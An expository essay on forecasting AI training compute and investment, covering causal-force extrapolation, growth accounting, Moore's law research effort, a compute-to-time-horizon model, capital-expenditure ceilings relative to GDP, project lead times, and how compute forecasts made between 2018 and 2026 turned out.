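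Splitting a trend can also make a forecast worse. J. Scott Armstrong (1999) warns in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making* that when a forecaster multiplies estimates together, their errors multiply too. If a forecaster overestimates each of three drivers by 20 percent, the total comes out 73 percent too high. Armstrong cites a review which found that multiplying separate estimates improves accuracy when the answer is very uncertain and the numbers are extremely large or small, but sometimes reduces it otherwise. The method works best for quantities like training compute, which exceeds 10²⁵ operations for the largest models.

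### When the known causes oppose the trend

A forecaster who has identified the drivers needs a rule for those whose causes no longer favour growth. *Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1993) proposed one for time series in general. It defined causal forces as the combined direction in which known causes push a series, and distinguished five kinds. Growth forces push the series up whatever its recent trend, as active marketing does with sales. Decay forces push it down, as better methods do with production costs. Supporting forces push it further in the direction it is already going. Opposing forces push it back, as when a company that is losing staff raises pay until fewer people leave. Regressing forces pull it towards an average, such as a baseball player's lifetime batting average.

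Their rule was "Do not extrapolate trends if they are contrary to causal forces." To test it, they compared a standard method that extends the recent trend with a forecast of no change. In 20 series from the Makridakis competition whose trends ran contrary to causal forces, the median error six years ahead was 19.9 percent for the trend forecast and 11.9 percent for the no-change forecast. One year ahead, the errors were 8.3 and 6.8 percent. Four other data sets gave similar results, with the no-change forecast reducing the error by about 17 percent in short forecasts and 43 percent in long ones.

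The same study supports extrapolation when the causes agree with the trend. In 84 such series, the trend method had about half the error of a no-change forecast. About a fifth of the economic forecasts involved contrary trends, so using the rule throughout would have reduced the average error by less than 4 percent one year ahead and almost 9 percent six years ahead. The larger gains in the later tests need caution, because 688 of the 943 short forecasts concerned the number of US Navy personnel in nine pay grades. Armstrong and Collopy had no information about the causes in those series and assumed that the causes always opposed the trend.

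A single series can have causes that push in opposite directions. French business inventories grow with prices and the size of the economy, but firms resist holding too much stock relative to their sales. Armstrong and Collopy suggest dividing inventories by national output, so that the forces for growth act on output and the opposing forces act on the ratio. They did not test this, but it fits training compute well. Developers have strong reasons to buy more and faster chips, while competition to release products discourages longer runs. If we apply the rule to each driver, we extend the trends in the number and speed of chips but hold the length of a run constant, which gives the 2.7-fold growth calculated above.

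### Two percent growth in the United States

A trend can stay straight for a very long time while it depends on drivers that have to stop. GDP per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. The economist Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, splits the growth since 1950 using two equations:

**y = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) × A × M × h × ℓ × (1 − s)**

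**A = (s × L)^γ**

GDP per person, *y*, depends on capital relative to output (*K/Y*), the stock of ideas (*A*), how well the economy allocates people and capital (*M*), skills from schooling (*h*) and the share of the population in work (*ℓ*). In the first equation, α measures how important capital is in production. A share *s* of the *L* workers does research, and the rest produce goods. More researchers produce more ideas, and γ measures how much this raises everyone's income. *K/Y* has barely changed, and *s* is so small that 1 − *s* stays close to 1. Taking logarithms turns the remaining factors into a sum.

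| Driver | Points of yearly growth | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.5 | Nearly one more year of schooling per decade, each worth about 6 percent |
| Share of population in work | 0.2 | A rise from about 55 to 62 percent |
| Better use of talent and capital | 0.3 | A rough figure, mainly for falling discrimination |
| Research intensity (*s*) | 0.7 | What remains of the growth in ideas |
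| Population growth | 0.3 | Labour force growth of 1 percent times a γ of one third |

Of the drivers of growth, only population growth could continue indefinitely. People can spend only so much of their lives in school, the shares of people in work and in research cannot exceed 100 percent, and an economy that already allocates everyone perfectly cannot gain more from reallocating them. If the other four drivers stop, growth falls to about 0.3 percent a year. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) suggests that even this rate is optimistic, because women in high-income countries have 1.7 children on average and a stable population requires just over two.

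Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He assumes a value for γ because the data do not separate the effect of each researcher from the growth in their number. In an earlier version, *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014), Fernald and Jones inferred a value of 0.38 from annual growth of 4.2 percent in research effort and 1.61 percent in ideas. Using that value would move less than a tenth of a point from research intensity to population, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure.

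The accounting is much less useful for predicting when growth will slow. The temporary drivers kept the trend going for more than half a century. A forecaster in 1970 could have said that years of schooling could not rise forever, but American graduation rates did not level off until the 1990s. Growth may have started to slow since then. Total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, grew by 1.1 percent a year in American private business from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6 percent a year from 2003 to 2022. One possible cause, according to Jones, is that research employment has grown more slowly since 2002 in the United States, the European Union and Japan.

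### The research effort behind Moore's law

Moore's law is an even straighter trend, and its hidden driver is research effort. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 until the 2010s, a continuous growth rate of 35 percent a year. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the research effort behind this growth in a 2020 paper. Jones reports that companies needed 18 times as much research to double chip density at the end of the period as in the early 1970s.

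The usual equation for research makes the growth rate of technology proportional to R^λ × A^(−β). *R* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology, and λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. A positive β means that each further percentage gain requires more effort. For growth to stay constant, λ times the growth rate of *R* must equal β times the growth rate of *A*. Bloom and his co-authors' results imply a β of about 0.2 for chips if λ is 1. To sustain 35 percent annual growth in *A*, research effort therefore had to grow by 0.2 × 35, or 7 percent a year, which multiplies it by nearly 18 over 41 years.

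The equation also implies that if companies had stopped adding researchers, growth would have slowed gradually as improvements became harder to find, falling to half its former rate after about 14 years. Chips would then have doubled in density every four years instead of every two. So a trend can bend too slowly for a break test to detect, even when its driver stops growing abruptly. Rising difficulty has a stronger effect in other fields. Bloom and his co-authors found a β of about 3 for the American economy as a whole and 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields.

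### From compute growth to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use the same research equation to forecast METR's time horizon. Their model is:

**Y = F(A × C)**

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

In the first equation, the 50% time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* and on *A*, a multiplier for the efficiency of algorithms. *A* doubles when algorithms need half as much compute for the same result. The function *F* can take any smooth form. In the second equation, developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use compute *E*, and improvements become harder to find as *A* rises.

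Whitfill and colleagues then derive the growth of the horizon. By the first equation it equals an elasticity ε, the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1 percent rise in *A* × *C*, multiplied by the combined growth of *A* and *C*. By the second equation, the growth of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth of *E*, the rate at which extra experiments just offset the increasing difficulty. It gets close within months when compute is growing as fast as it has been. If companies divide their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, *C* and *E* both grow as fast as the total, and

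**growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute.**

From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and total compute grew at steady rates. Since λ and β are constants, ε must have been constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

If ε is constant and the algorithms stay the same, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each family has models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. With a single slope for all 30 data points, differences in compute explained 90.6 percent of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. The line flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta had trained its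 small and large models on the same amount of text. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 94.9 percent. The estimated ε was 0.454, so ten times the compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The test supports the constant slope, but it does not distinguish this model from other constant-slope models, and it covers only two families. A curve that allows the slope to decline fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. With a declining slope, a coming slowdown in compute would delay models with a one-week horizon by seven years, compared with two years under a constant slope.

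For their main forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information had reported in September 2025. They assumed that the number of operations each dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward, and a model with a one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If the horizon is measured at an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years.

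More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose growth falls to a third of its old rate. A milestone that would have come two years after the slowdown now comes six years after it, a delay of four years. If the slowdown comes one year later, the delay shrinks to two years. Small changes in projected spending can therefore move the forecast a lot.

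According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has since made larger plans, committing to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The model's result depends on how fast compute grows, so higher spending in one year does not change it by itself. With better chips, tripling spending means about fourfold growth in compute in 2026, which is at least as fast as the past trend and gives no sign of an early slowdown. But the projected slowdown comes in 2028, and spending in 2026 is weak evidence about it. If OpenAI has only brought forward money it meant to spend later, compute will grow more slowly from 2028 to 2030 than Whitfill and colleagues assumed.

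A bigger problem is that the time horizon, which doubled about every seven months in their data, now grows about tenfold a year. Compute and the horizon had grown at nearly the same rate in OpenAI's record, so to explain this on its own, compute would have to grow about tenfold a year, far faster than fourfold. Changes to METR's tasks may account for part of the difference, but something besides compute has probably contributed to the growth too.

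The model leaves out one possible driver, research labour. It assumes that only experimental compute limits research, so neither human researchers nor AI systems doing their work can speed up progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without extra compute. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the equation, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by 45 percent instead of 50. This small difference would be larger if AI systems could do a growing share of the research and the effective number of researchers rose much faster.

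### When a new driver replaces an old one

The best argument for trusting the straight line is that people look for a new source of growth when an old one runs out. A forecaster who counts only the drivers he knows will see each of them approaching a limit and miss whatever comes next. Steam engines, electricity, the internal combustion engine and semiconductors did not raise American growth above 2 percent, and Jones suggests that growth may have stayed there because a major new technology arrived every few decades. If the number of researchers grows more slowly elsewhere, researchers in China and India could make up for it. So could more women inventors, whose share of American inventors rose from 4 percent in 1976 to 12 percent in 2020.

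Processor clock speed, the number of basic cycles a processor completes per second, shows how well this argument can work and where it fails. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz in 1971, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, an increase of about 30 percent a year. Until then, engineers could lower the voltage whenever they made transistors smaller, so faster chips did not overheat. By the mid-2000s, current leaked through the tiny transistors even when they were switched off, and engineers could not lower the voltage much further. At the old rate, clock speeds would have reached nearly 700 gigahertz by 2024, but Intel's fastest chip for personal computers that year peaked at 6.2 gigahertz.

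Transistor counts kept rising. The Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million transistors, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion, so the count doubled on average in just under two years. Designers used the extra transistors to build chips that perform many calculations at once. A forecaster who had concluded from clock speeds that computing power would stop growing would have been badly wrong, especially about AI, because the calculations for training a neural network can largely be done in parallel. Programs that must run one step after another gained much less.

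Even the transistor trend depended partly on larger chips. Transistors per square millimetre rose about 88-fold between the Pentium 4 and the H100, doubling every 2.8 years. The rest of the increase in transistors per chip came from chip area, which grew more than sevenfold. Manufacturers therefore kept the count on its earlier trend partly by substituting larger chips for gains in density, but chip area is also limited.

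A large cut in the growth of investment would probably affect the trend, since almost everyone accepts that the trend would break if companies stopped investing altogether. Some forecasters still conclude that calendar time predicts progress better than investment does, because the forces that speed a trend up and slow it down tend to cancel out. But Moore's law is not evidence that inputs don't matter, since companies kept its pace steady by increasing their research effort 18-fold.

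The forecaster can test a proposed replacement for a lost driver by checking whether it grows fast enough to make up the difference. If training runs stop getting longer, compute can keep growing 4.17-fold a year only if the computing power used in each run grows that fast, up from about 2.7-fold a year before. Developers could get some of that extra power by using more of the chips they already own. Sevilla and Edelman believe that xAI trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips, at a site that had between 100,000 and 200,000. A developer that went from using half of a site's chips to using all of them would double the computing power in its run. This would replace about 20 months of growth from longer runs, but it can happen only once.

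Larger sites are a more durable replacement. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. If training runs grew at the same rate, this would recover a little under half of the lost growth. Developers could grow their runs faster by spreading each one over several sites, but they would then depend more heavily on the world's supply of chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of all AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of the world's AI compute within about three years.

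## Working out how long investment can keep doubling

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price pointed out that the number of scientists had been doubling about every 15 years, while the population doubled only about every 50. Another hundredfold increase, he wrote, would give "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population". That increase would take a century at the old rate, so the growth had to stop before then, and Price expected it to slow much sooner.

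The growth in spending slowed almost at once. According to the US National Science Foundation, American spending on research and development rose from about 1.3 percent of GDP in 1953 to 2.8 percent in 1964. Had the share kept growing at that rate, about 7 percent a year, it would have reached 100 percent in 2015. Instead the federal government cut back on space and defence research, and the share fell to little more than 2 percent by the late 1970s. It did not pass 3 percent until around 2019. Price was right that the trend could not last, but it ended half a century before spending would have equalled GDP.

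### The formula for the years left

Suppose spending is now *S* and grows at a continuous rate *g*ₛ, while the most that anyone could spend is *C*, which grows at a rate *g*꜀. Both rates are again yearly changes in the natural logarithm, so growth of 50 percent a year counts as 0.41. After *T* years spending is S × e^(gₛT) and the ceiling is C × e^(g꜀T). The two are equal when

**T = ln(C/S) / (gₛ − g꜀).**

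If the ceiling grows as fast as spending, spending never reaches it.

A rough estimate of the ceiling is enough for a fast trend because only the ceiling's logarithm enters the formula. A ceiling ten times higher adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the numerator. The table shows how many years that adds if the ceiling grows by 5 percent a year.

| Yearly growth of spending | Years added by a ceiling ten times higher |
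|---|---|
| 10 percent | 50 |
| 30 percent | 10.8 |
| 100 percent (doubling) | 3.6 |
| 900 percent (tenfold) | 1.0 |

The method is therefore quite informative for a very fast trend, but nearly useless for a slow one unless the forecaster knows the ceiling well. Errors in the growth rate are more serious, because halving the difference between the two rates doubles the estimated time, however fast the trend.

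### Carey's calculation of 2018

Ryan Carey (2018) applied this reasoning to the largest AI experiments in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the research project AI Impacts. OpenAI had just reported that the computing power used in such experiments was doubling every 3.5 months. It had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. Doubling every 3.5 months means growing tenfold every 0.97 years.

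The price of computing was falling at the same time, so costs rose more slowly than computing power. Carey used rates of price decline ranging from tenfold every 4 years, based on the long-run trend, to tenfold every 12 years, based on more recent data. He concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

Carey set current spending at $10 million, his rough estimate of what AlphaGo Zero cost. Demis Hassabis, the head of its developer DeepMind, had said that the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but DeepMind also used that hardware for other projects. The final training run would also have cost $35 million at Google's public prices. Carey guessed that Google's own costs were about a tenth of that, so he estimated about $3 million for the run and up to $10 million for the whole experiment.

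Carey based the ceiling on past spending by the US government, the richest possible buyer, which he said had spent 1 percent of GDP on the Manhattan Project and about 0.5 percent on NASA during the Apollo programme. One percent of GDP in 2018 was about $200 billion, or 20,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero. Reaching that level would take 4.3 tenfold increases, or 5 to 6 years. For private companies, Carey set the ceiling at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. He also considered specialised hardware that would make computing 1,000 times cheaper than the usual trend would.

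| Case | Growth in cost | Carey's result (years) | Corrected result (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, up to $200 billion | 20,000-fold | 4.9 to 6.0 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| Private company, up to $20 billion | 2,000-fold | 3.7 to 4.6 | 3.5 to 4.2 |
| Extra time from much cheaper hardware | 1,000-fold | 3.4 to 4.2 | 3.2 to 3.8 |

The last column corrects a footnote in which Carey used 0.97, the number of years per tenfold increase in computing power, as if it were the number of tenfold increases per year, which is 1.03. The correction shortens the estimates by at most about six months. Carey rounded his results to 3.5 to 4.5 years for companies and 3 to 4 extra years for cheaper hardware, and gave 3.5 to 10 years as the range for the whole trend.

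The evidence for Carey's ceiling is also weaker than it looks. According to the source he quotes, the Manhattan Project's total cost over three years was nearly 1 percent of a single year's GDP, so its annual cost was well below that. But halving the ceiling brings the date forward by only four or five months. Carey also held the ceiling fixed, and letting it grow with the economy at 5 percent a year would delay the date by one or two months.

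The growth rate mattered far more. Since 2018, the compute of the largest models has grown about fourfold a year instead of more than tenfold. At the slower rate, the same experiment would have taken 8 to 12 years to reach $200 billion. Carey presented his figures as upper bounds and said the trend might stop sooner, for instance if AI research proved less useful than investors hoped.

### The same calculation for 2026

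Most of the money for AI computing now comes from a few large companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) in 2025, according to the Financial Times. They plan to spend a total of $720 to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* by the technology analyst Charles Fitzgerald (2026). The middle of that range is 78 percent above the 2025 figure.

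The International Monetary Fund expects US GDP to be $32.64 trillion in 2026 (Minfin, *Світова економіка перевищить $128 трлн*, 2026), so the four companies' spending is about 2.2 percent of GDP. Past booms suggest where a ceiling might lie. *16 charts that explain the AI boom* (Williams, 2025) cites an estimate that railway investment peaked at about 6 percent of the US economy in the 1880s. A source that Carey quotes puts nuclear weapons at 30 percent of American defence spending around 1950, when defence took up to 15 percent of GDP, so the weapons cost up to 4.5 percent of GDP. A ceiling of 5 percent would fit these cases. Ten percent of GDP would be more than half of all private investment in the United States today.

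The table gives the years left, counted from the middle of 2026, if GDP grows by 5 percent a year before inflation.

| Ceiling (share of US GDP) | Amount in 2026 | Spending grows 78% a year | 37% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | $0.98 trillion | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 5 percent | $1.63 trillion | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 percent | $3.26 trillion | 2.8 | 5.6 | 11.2 |

At the present rate, spending reaches the lowest ceiling early in 2027 and the highest in the spring of 2029. Fitzgerald thinks the total will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027, which would take growth of 37 percent. At that rate, spending wouldn't reach the highest ceiling until early 2032. The choice between these two growth rates matters about as much as the choice between a 5 percent and a 12 percent ceiling.

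GDP has lately grown faster than the table assumes. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts GDP growth, before adjusting for inflation, at an annual rate of 6.2 percent. At that rate, investment would reach the 10 percent ceiling about three weeks later.

Computing power would keep growing at the ceiling, because spending could still rise with GDP and each dollar would buy more as chips improved. Assuming price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year, the amount of computing power bought annually now grows about 2.4-fold a year, and this would slow to about 1.4-fold at the ceiling. It would then double every two years instead of every nine or ten months.

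### How much of the spending is for AI

These totals include a good deal besides AI. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) calls the whole sum AI-related, but Amazon also buys warehouses and Google buys servers for its search engine. By Fitzgerald's figures, only 65 percent of Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 went to AWS, its cloud-computing business. Even if the other three companies spent everything on computing, computing would make up 89 percent of the total, and part of that serves ordinary cloud customers. The companies do not publish an exact figure for AI, but three-quarters of the total is a reasonable guess.

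Some of the money also leaves the country. Williams estimates that 70 to 75 percent of big technology companies' capital expenditure goes to the United States. Much of that pays for imported equipment, as the economist James Hamilton notes in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), so the spending adds less to GDP than its size suggests. The ratio of spending to GDP is therefore a better measure of what the country could afford than of the share of its output that goes into AI.

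If three-quarters of the spending is for AI, and 73 percent of that is in the United States, the relevant amount falls by 45 percent. At present growth, this delays each date by only about 14 months. The correction is harder if the AI share is rising. Suppose it was 60 percent in 2025 and 75 percent in 2026. AI spending would then have grown 2.2-fold in a year, faster than total spending, but moving the rest of companies' budgets to AI would raise it by only another third. Extrapolating the 2.2-fold growth would soon put AI spending above total spending.

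Correcting other omissions would bring the dates closer. The rocket company SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, plans to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in its data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. But US GDP may be too small a base for comparison, because these companies sell and borrow all over the world. World GDP is about four times as large, so spending that keeps growing at its present rate would reach 10 percent of it 2.6 years after reaching 10 percent of US GDP.

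### Money, power and chips

Companies reach other limits on investment well before the limit set by GDP. They can easily pay for investment as long as it costs less than the cash their businesses bring in. In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies took in $401.7 billion from their operations and invested $257.4 billion. The Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) reports that in the same months of 2026 they took in $498 billion and invested $496.7 billion. Investment had grown by 93 percent and operating cash by 24 percent, so by the autumn of 2026 investment was using almost all of that cash.

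Growth did not stop there, because companies can borrow or sell shares. The four companies and Oracle, another cloud company, issued $218 billion of bonds in the same nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Business Standard reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion from shares and Meta $95 billion. LaC News24 also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital expenditure could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the companies' cash flow would cover. If spending kept growing at its present rate, it would reach $1.3 trillion that year, and the gap would widen to about $300 billion.

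Outside investors therefore have more say than they had a year ago, and they have begun to object. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value after publishing their third-quarter results. But they still expect to spend more in 2027, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan." A forecaster who treated operating cash as a fixed limit on investment would have predicted a slowdown that hasn't happened yet.

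Late deliveries from suppliers can also hold back investment, even when companies are willing to spend more. Microsoft lowered its spending plan for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

Shortages can also hide a slowdown by raising prices. US prices for computers and related equipment had been falling, but in the third quarter of 2026 they rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent, according to the economist Dean Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026). If prices rose that fast for a year, spending 78 percent more would buy only 57 percent more equipment. One quarter's figure for all computers is a poor guide to the price of AI chips, but a forecaster who tracks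 only dollars could mistake rising prices for growing capacity. Baker also reports that builders in parts of the country cannot find enough construction workers, and that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025.

Electricity supply may be harder to expand. Williams puts the cost of data-centre capacity at about $50 billion per gigawatt, so spending 5 percent of US GDP on data centres would add about 33 gigawatts a year. The International Energy Agency expected the world's data centres to increase their electricity use from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030, equivalent to about 10 gigawatts of extra constant demand each year. The highest forecast Williams lists, 1,400 terawatt-hours, would add about 19 gigawatts a year. Data centres do not always run at full power, so the gap is a little smaller than these figures suggest, but this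 investment would still need far more electricity than energy forecasters expected in 2025.

### Longer lead times

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that investment would also slow because larger projects have longer lead times. They define lead time as the time between planning a project to build a new AI model and deploying the model. Nobody knows in advance what a much larger investment will earn, so investors prefer to increase their spending in steps and look at the returns from each step before paying for the next. Larger steps require bigger construction projects, so investors have to wait longer for the returns.

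| Main constraint | One company's investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 |

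Edelman and Ho conclude from these estimates that each tenfold increase in investment lengthens the lead time by about a year. They apply this to OpenAI, which they believed had over $15 billion worth of computing equipment, a value growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, OpenAI's cluster would be worth $1 trillion by about 2030. Edelman and Ho estimate that the lengthening waits would push the date back by some five years, to about 2035.

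A delay of five years makes sense if the waits accumulate, even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases. That growth takes a little over five steps of 2.2-fold. Each step adds about 0.34 years to the lead time, so the first step takes 0.34 years longer than before, the second 0.68 years longer, and so on. Over five steps, these delays add up to 5.1 years.

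The result depends heavily on the one-year estimate, which Edelman and Ho are unsure of. They say lead times might grow by only 4 months per tenfold increase, instead of 8. By the same arithmetic, growth of 8 months would delay the trillion-dollar cluster by about 3.4 years, and growth of 4 months would delay it by about 1.7 years.

Edelman and Ho also doubt that investors must always wait for a finished product. Better benchmarks might show earlier what a model will be worth. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government determined to build quickly could pay for everything at once. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such projects usually take one to two years. AI might eventually speed up construction. They still expect a slowdown, but say they are confident only about its direction. They add that the argument applies to all of a company's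 computing equipment, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of it.

Spending has not followed this pattern so far. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four large companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending grew by about 64 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in 2026. OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in 2026, faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho started from. Companies also seem less willing than the argument assumes to wait for returns before committing more money. By the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its capital expenditure for the year.

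Lead times are still a problem despite those commitments. Companies may be ordering so far ahead because suppliers need years to deliver, and equipment ordered in 2026 will count as spending in later years even if its buyers have lost confidence by then. New orders would therefore show a loss of confidence sooner than capital expenditure would.

### Ceilings that move

The strongest objection to all these dates is that AI's success would raise the limit on investment. Epoch AI makes this argument in another article. When it appeared, spending on all computing hardware was about 0.6 percent of US GDP, while workers' pay was about 60 percent. If AI could do any job a person can do, companies would have reason to spend as much on computing as they now spend on wages, a hundredfold increase.

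According to the article, companies will spend a larger share of their money on AI as it gets cheaper if it replaces other things they pay for, above all labour, and a smaller share if it mostly works alongside them. Spending on computers has followed both patterns. It rose as a share of GDP for decades as prices fell, reaching about 1 percent in 2000, then declined after the dot-com crash, possibly because most people who wanted a computer had one. A forecaster in 1999 could have used forty years of data to argue that the share would keep rising. In the article's view, AI is likely to be different because it could replace labour, but spending would level off if AI stopped at roughly the abilities of chatbots.

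At present growth, even a much higher ceiling would not delay the limit for long. The four companies' spending would rise from 2.2 to 60 percent of GDP in 6.2 years, only 3.4 years after it passed 10 percent. If GDP grew by 10 percent a year instead of 5, spending would reach the 10 percent ceiling only about three months later. With GDP growth of 30 percent a year, which the Epoch article describes as possible with AI that can do all human work, it would reach that ceiling nearly two years later than with 5 percent growth.

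The ceiling also has to rise before investment reaches it. Extra output from AI in 2035 can't fund data centres in 2028 unless investors are willing to lend against it. The best early evidence of whether the ceiling is rising fast enough is how much customers pay. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud revenue grew by 103 percent at Google and 39 percent at Amazon, or 59 percent for the two together. That is much faster than the growth in the companies' total operating cash, but slower than the 84 percent growth in the four companies' capital expenditure. AWS alone invested $51 billion in the quarter, more than its $46 billion in sales.

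If spending grows by only 37 percent in 2027 and cloud revenue keeps growing at its current rate, revenue will start to catch up with spending. Investment could then keep growing for longer than the table's first column suggests, but only because its growth would already have slowed.

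## How forecasts about AI training compute turned out, 2018 to 2026

Carey's forecast and several later ones started from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis of the largest AI training runs since 2012. OpenAI now gives the doubling time for training compute as 3.4 months. Carey used 3.5 because OpenAI originally rounded its fitted value of 3.43 up, as a copy of the text at AI Impacts shows.

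OpenAI based the trend on 15 systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough information available to estimate that compute. It aimed to estimate each system's compute to within a factor of two or three, a small error next to the 300,000-fold rise over the period. In 2019 it added systems from 1959 to 2012, whose compute had doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law. The series therefore had a clear structural break, with only about five years of data after it.

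OpenAI expected cost to eventually limit the number of chips in a training run, but thought the trend could last "several more years" if the economic incentive was strong enough.

### Five more years

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, went further at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in June 2018, saying that OpenAI expected the growth to continue for another five years with existing hardware technology. He compared it to a phone battery that at first lasts a day, then 800 years, and five years later 100 million years. Going from 800 years to 100 million is a 125,000-fold increase, or about 17 doublings. Carey gives AlphaGo Zero's training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, which is 1.6 × 10²³ operations. Brockman's forecast therefore implies a run of about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in mid-2023.

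Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a thousandth of the forecast. That was 125 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero used, or seven doublings instead of the predicted 17.

In his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman also expected the trend to continue, but he made a weaker claim about the next five years, writing that existing methods allowed "substantial increases in compute each year" for at least that long. The 125-fold increase that followed was substantial but uneven. The record for training compute did not quite double between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in May 2020, then grew nearly 70-fold by GPT-4.

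### Which models to count

The pause was visible by early 2021. Alex Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found less than one doubling in the three years from 2018, compared with about ten in the three years before. He estimated that a run would need about 100 times GPT-3's compute to return to OpenAI's trend line, at a cost of $0.2 to $1.5 billion. Starting from AlphaGo Zero and doubling its compute every 3.4 months gives an even larger shortfall of more than 2,000-fold, which suggests that AlphaGo Zero was well above the line.

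There were so few very large training runs that whether the trend still held could depend on a single estimate. The dispute under Lyzhov's post concerned AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the computer game StarCraft. An earlier estimate of its compute was 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly on trend, based on the assumption that its developer, DeepMind, had trained 600 agents for 14 days each. Lyzhov thought those agents had shared the 14 days. He used figures from a later paper, 12 agents over 44 days, and got 2 × 10²³. A commenter then pointed out that he had confused chips with circuit boards, and lowered the figure to 6 × 10²², which was one-fortieth of the original estimate and less than AlphaGo Zero had used.

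Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, used data on 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022, which made the result less dependent on any one model. They found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, or grown about fourfold a year. They also repeated the analysis for different dates and groups of models.

| Models | Period | Number | Doubling time (months) |
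|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's selection | 2012 to 2017 | 15 | 3.4 |
| All models | September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 |
| Large-scale models only | September 2015 to December 2017 | 7 | 3.0 |
| All models | December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 |
| Large-scale models only | December 2017 to February 2022 | 15 | 8.7 |
| All models | September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 |

When Sevilla and colleagues used OpenAI's date range, they came close to OpenAI's result, even though they had twice as many models. OpenAI had described its period fairly well, but the period was unusual. After 2017, growth slowed only a little across all notable models, but the doubling time for the largest ones almost tripled.

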